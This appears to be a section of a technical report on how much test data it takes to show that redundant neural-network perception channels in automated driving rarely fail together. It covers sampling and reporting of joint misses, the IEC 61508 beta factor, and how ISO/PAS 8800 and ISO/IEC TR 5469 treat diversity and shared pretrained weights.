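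A more serious objection is that the calculation treats every perception failure as a fatal accident. Most missed objects hurt nobody, so a system could tolerate more than one joint failure per 5 billion kilometres, but nobody knows how many more. Gottschalk and colleagues note that counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100. In the best case, the direct test would still need roughly 15 billion frames.

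### Why proving a low correlation costs as much as the direct test

The saving from redundancy also requires evidence that ρ is low. Gottschalk and colleagues assume the ideal outcome, in which the true correlation is zero and the measured one is too. The uncertainty in a correlation measured on N cases is about z/√N, where z depends on the confidence level. For the full saving, that uncertainty must be no larger than the failure rate of one channel, √p_tol. Solving for N gives

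N ≈ z²/p_tol

Showing with 95 percent confidence that ρ is not too high takes 13.5 billion kilometres of test data, since z² is 2.7. The direct test takes 15 billion, so measuring ρ first and then multiplying the channels' failure rates saves almost nothing.

To show that channel 2 repeats fewer than 1 in 100 of channel 1's failures, a team needs about 300 failures of channel 1, none of them repeated by channel 2. This is the zero-failure bound applied to channel 1's failures instead of to all cases. If channel 1 fails once in 50 million kilometres, collecting 300 failures takes 15 billion kilometres, the same distance a direct test needs.

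A statistical test for independence does not get around this. Gottschalk and colleagues ran χ² tests, which compare the observed number of joint failures with the number expected under independence, on all their pairs of small networks. The tests rejected independence every time, even at a correlation of 0.07 among the hardest letters.

But passing such a test would prove little. If the two pedestrian detection channels failed independently, they would be expected to miss one object together in 10,000. Finding three joint misses would not be a statistically significant excess at the usual 5 percent level, although a rate three times as high could matter a great deal.

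### Comparing designs at error rates that tests can reach

It is much easier to show which of two designs has fewer joint failures, as long as the channels fail often enough to be counted. In a test with 10,000 objects, each channel of the pedestrian detector misses about 100. Both channels miss the same object about 60 times at ρ = 0.6 and about 26 times at ρ = 0.25. Those counts vary randomly by roughly 8 and 5, so a gap of 34 is hard to explain by chance. With 6,000 objects, a team would still have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

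Small differences are much harder to detect. At ρ = 0.5 the pair would miss about 50 objects together, and a test on 10,000 objects cannot reliably distinguish 50 joint misses from 60. A team would need about 90,000 objects for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many of the gains in the experiments on seeds, recipes and checkpoints were this small or smaller, so a team that tests such a change on a few thousand objects may be choosing between designs by luck.

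A team comparing candidate channels should test them all on the same objects. Suppose it keeps channel 1 and compares two replacements for channel 2. Only the 100 objects that channel 1 missed affect the joint miss rate, so the team can run both candidates on those and count how many each finds. Testing more candidates takes no extra labels. But if the team tries ten and picks the best, part of the winner's lead will probably be luck, so the final pair needs a fresh test set.

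The result shows that one design beat another at about 1 miss in 100 on that mix of objects. It can justify choosing that design, but it can't support a claim about 1 failure in a million.

### Sampling and reporting

The calculations so far assume independent cases, which driving data rarely provide. Ten pedestrians in one foggy street are closer to one independent observation than to ten. Gottschalk and colleagues use a 10-metre spacing, which they call an ad hoc assumption. It removes near-duplicate frames, but frames 10 metres apart can still share the same fog.

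If a test set has m objects per scene and the correlation between joint misses within a scene is r, its effective sample size is the number of objects divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 1,000 scenes of ten objects and r = 0.1, the 10,000 objects give about as much information as 5,300 independent ones. It is safer to sample whole drives at random, from different days and places, and to keep each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set.

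Labelling should include frames on which neither channel reported anything, because the joint misses are in those frames. A team that labels only frames with detections to save money will not find them. Gottschalk and colleagues also do not discount frames without other road users, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that looked harmless.

One suggestion is to have a strong network label some of the data automatically. For redundant channels, this is risky if the labelling network is related to the channels' backbones. If both channels and the labelling network miss the same pedestrian, the test counts the channels' shared miss as correct, and the measured ρ comes out too low.

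Some conditions need their own test samples because they can affect both channels. For a camera and a lidar, these include fog, heavy rain, long distance, partial occlusion and small objects. For two camera channels, they also include darkness and glare. Two channels that share a checkpoint also need tests on things their task data barely cover, such as overturned vehicles or people in unusual clothing, because fine-tuning had few examples with which to correct the checkpoint's errors on them.

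The sample size for each condition can be based on how common the condition is. If 5% of objects appear in fog, fog contributes 0.05 times its joint miss rate to the overall joint miss rate. To keep that contribution below 1 in 20,000, the joint miss rate in fog must be below 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 foggy objects without a joint miss would show. A random sample would need 60,000 objects to include that many foggy ones.

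Oversampling a condition such as fog distorts the overall joint miss rate unless the team corrects for it. Suppose both channels miss 30% of objects in fog and 1% elsewhere, independently within each condition. In a test set that is half fog, they miss about 4.5% of objects together. If only 5% of objects on the road are in fog, the joint miss rate on the road is 0.46%, about a tenth of the test-set rate. The team therefore has to weight each condition's rate by that condition's share of objects on the road, and its estimates of those shares can be wrong.

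A useful report gives four counts for each condition: objects both channels found, objects only channel 1 missed, objects only channel 2 missed and objects both missed. These counts let a reader check every measure of overlap, including J, ρ and the break-even correlation, without the raw data. The report also gives the uncertainty next to the counts. If channel 2 repeats 26 of channel 1's 100 misses, the 95 percent interval for the repeated share runs from about 18% to 36%. The interval is wider when scenes are clustered, and a team can estimate how much wider by repeatedly resampling whole drives and recalculating the share. The report needs the same four counts for false alarms.

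### The beta factor

To account for correlated failures, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both channels. A failure rate λ then splits into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*).

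The same split works for failures per case. If each channel fails with probability p, the joint failure rate is approximately

J ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

For small p this is close to βp + p², which is Gottschalk and colleagues' approximation with β in place of ρ. So β and ρ are practically the same number for two equally good channels that rarely fail. Engineers estimate ρ by counting joint failures, but they usually base β on a judgement about causes.

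The beta factor also sets a floor on the pair's failure rate. Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* works through the standard's two-channel formula and finds that the rate can't go below βλ, however often technicians test the hardware. It uses β = 2%, from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. Well above the floor, making each channel ten times more reliable makes the pair a hundred times more reliable, but near the floor the gain is only tenfold. The two-channel formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) has separate beta factors for failures that the system's self-tests detect and failures that stay hidden.

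In IEC 61508, engineers estimate β by answering 37 scored questions in eight groups, on topics such as physical separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe another method, which starts from a maximum of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the company's safety culture. The measured correlations between neural networks are mostly higher than all three maximums. For example, the correlation was 0.79 for two fine-tuned copies on clip art.

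A β value taken from hardware could therefore be badly wrong for two networks. With β = 2%, both channels of the pedestrian detector would miss the same object in about 3 of 10,000 cases. If the true ρ were 0.6, they would do so in 60.

The method was not designed for this use. IEC (2010) describes the relevant annex as a way to quantify hardware-related common cause failures, and a summary of the IEC (2025) draft of the next edition still does. A network that misses a crouching child in an image will miss the child every time it receives that image, so the fault is in the design rather than in a worn component. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and according to the Analog Devices article, the contribution of systematic failures is generally considered unquantifiable.

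### What the standards accept as diversity

A shared checkpoint could escape notice under the checklist. Govardhan Rao and colleagues extended the 37 questions to 70, and eleven of these concern diversity, such as whether the sensors use different physical principles and whether the channels run separately developed embedded software. None covers training data or pretrained weights. Two teams that separately fine-tune the same checkpoint could honestly answer yes to the software question.

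ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, builds on ISO 26262. According to UL Solutions, a safety certification company, it adapts parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to handle performance limitations. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) follows the same division, covering errors that come from the limits of the trained model and assuming that developers address hardware and platform faults elsewhere. A blind spot that two networks share because of their pretraining is a limit of the trained models, even if all the hardware works perfectly.

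The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has an annex of example measures. It lists architectural redundancy under one heading and transfer learning, which means starting from weights trained for another task, under another, among the training measures for safety. That grouping makes sense for a single channel, because good pretrained weights usually improve accuracy. In a redundant pair, however, transfer learning can create a common cause of failure, so a team that takes measures from both headings should check their combined effect.

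ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more explicit about diversity. It is a technical report that describes options without prescribing one method. Its text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, recommends combining redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely. Two networks with the same function can differ in these respects:

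- the development team
- the labelling rules
- the formulation of the problem
- the training data
- the hardware they run on
- the sensors
- the self-checking method
- the AI technology itself

The list does not include pretrained weights. "Different training data" might cover the pretraining images, but a team could just as easily read it as the task data alone. Two channels fine-tuned from the same DINOv2 checkpoint could then meet half the list by using different teams, labelling rules, task data and hardware, even though they started from identical weights.

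Of the items on the list, different sensors and very different pretraining data lowered ρ considerably, while disjoint halves of one small dataset helped only a little. No experiment covered here tested separate teams or labelling rules. Independent training alone isn't enough to make models rarely fail on the same inputs, though the technical report describes a form of redundancy that relies on it. On clip art, two networks trained separately from scratch repeated 87% of each other's errors.

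According to the technical report, a list of differences between redundant networks is not enough for a safety argument based on redundancy. Developers should also demonstrate through simulation that the networks have no common cause failures. Simulation is useful for this because every object comes with a correct label without manual work, and a team can generate 30,000 foggy crossings as easily as 300.

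Simulated testing can't show that the channels have no common cause of failure. N simulated cases without a joint failure are evidence for a joint failure rate below about 3/N, but only for the kinds of scene the simulator produces. Gottschalk and colleagues name the limited number of object models and the limited variety of environments as gaps between simulated and real testing. A blind spot that both channels inherited from web photographs may well involve an object that nobody modeled.
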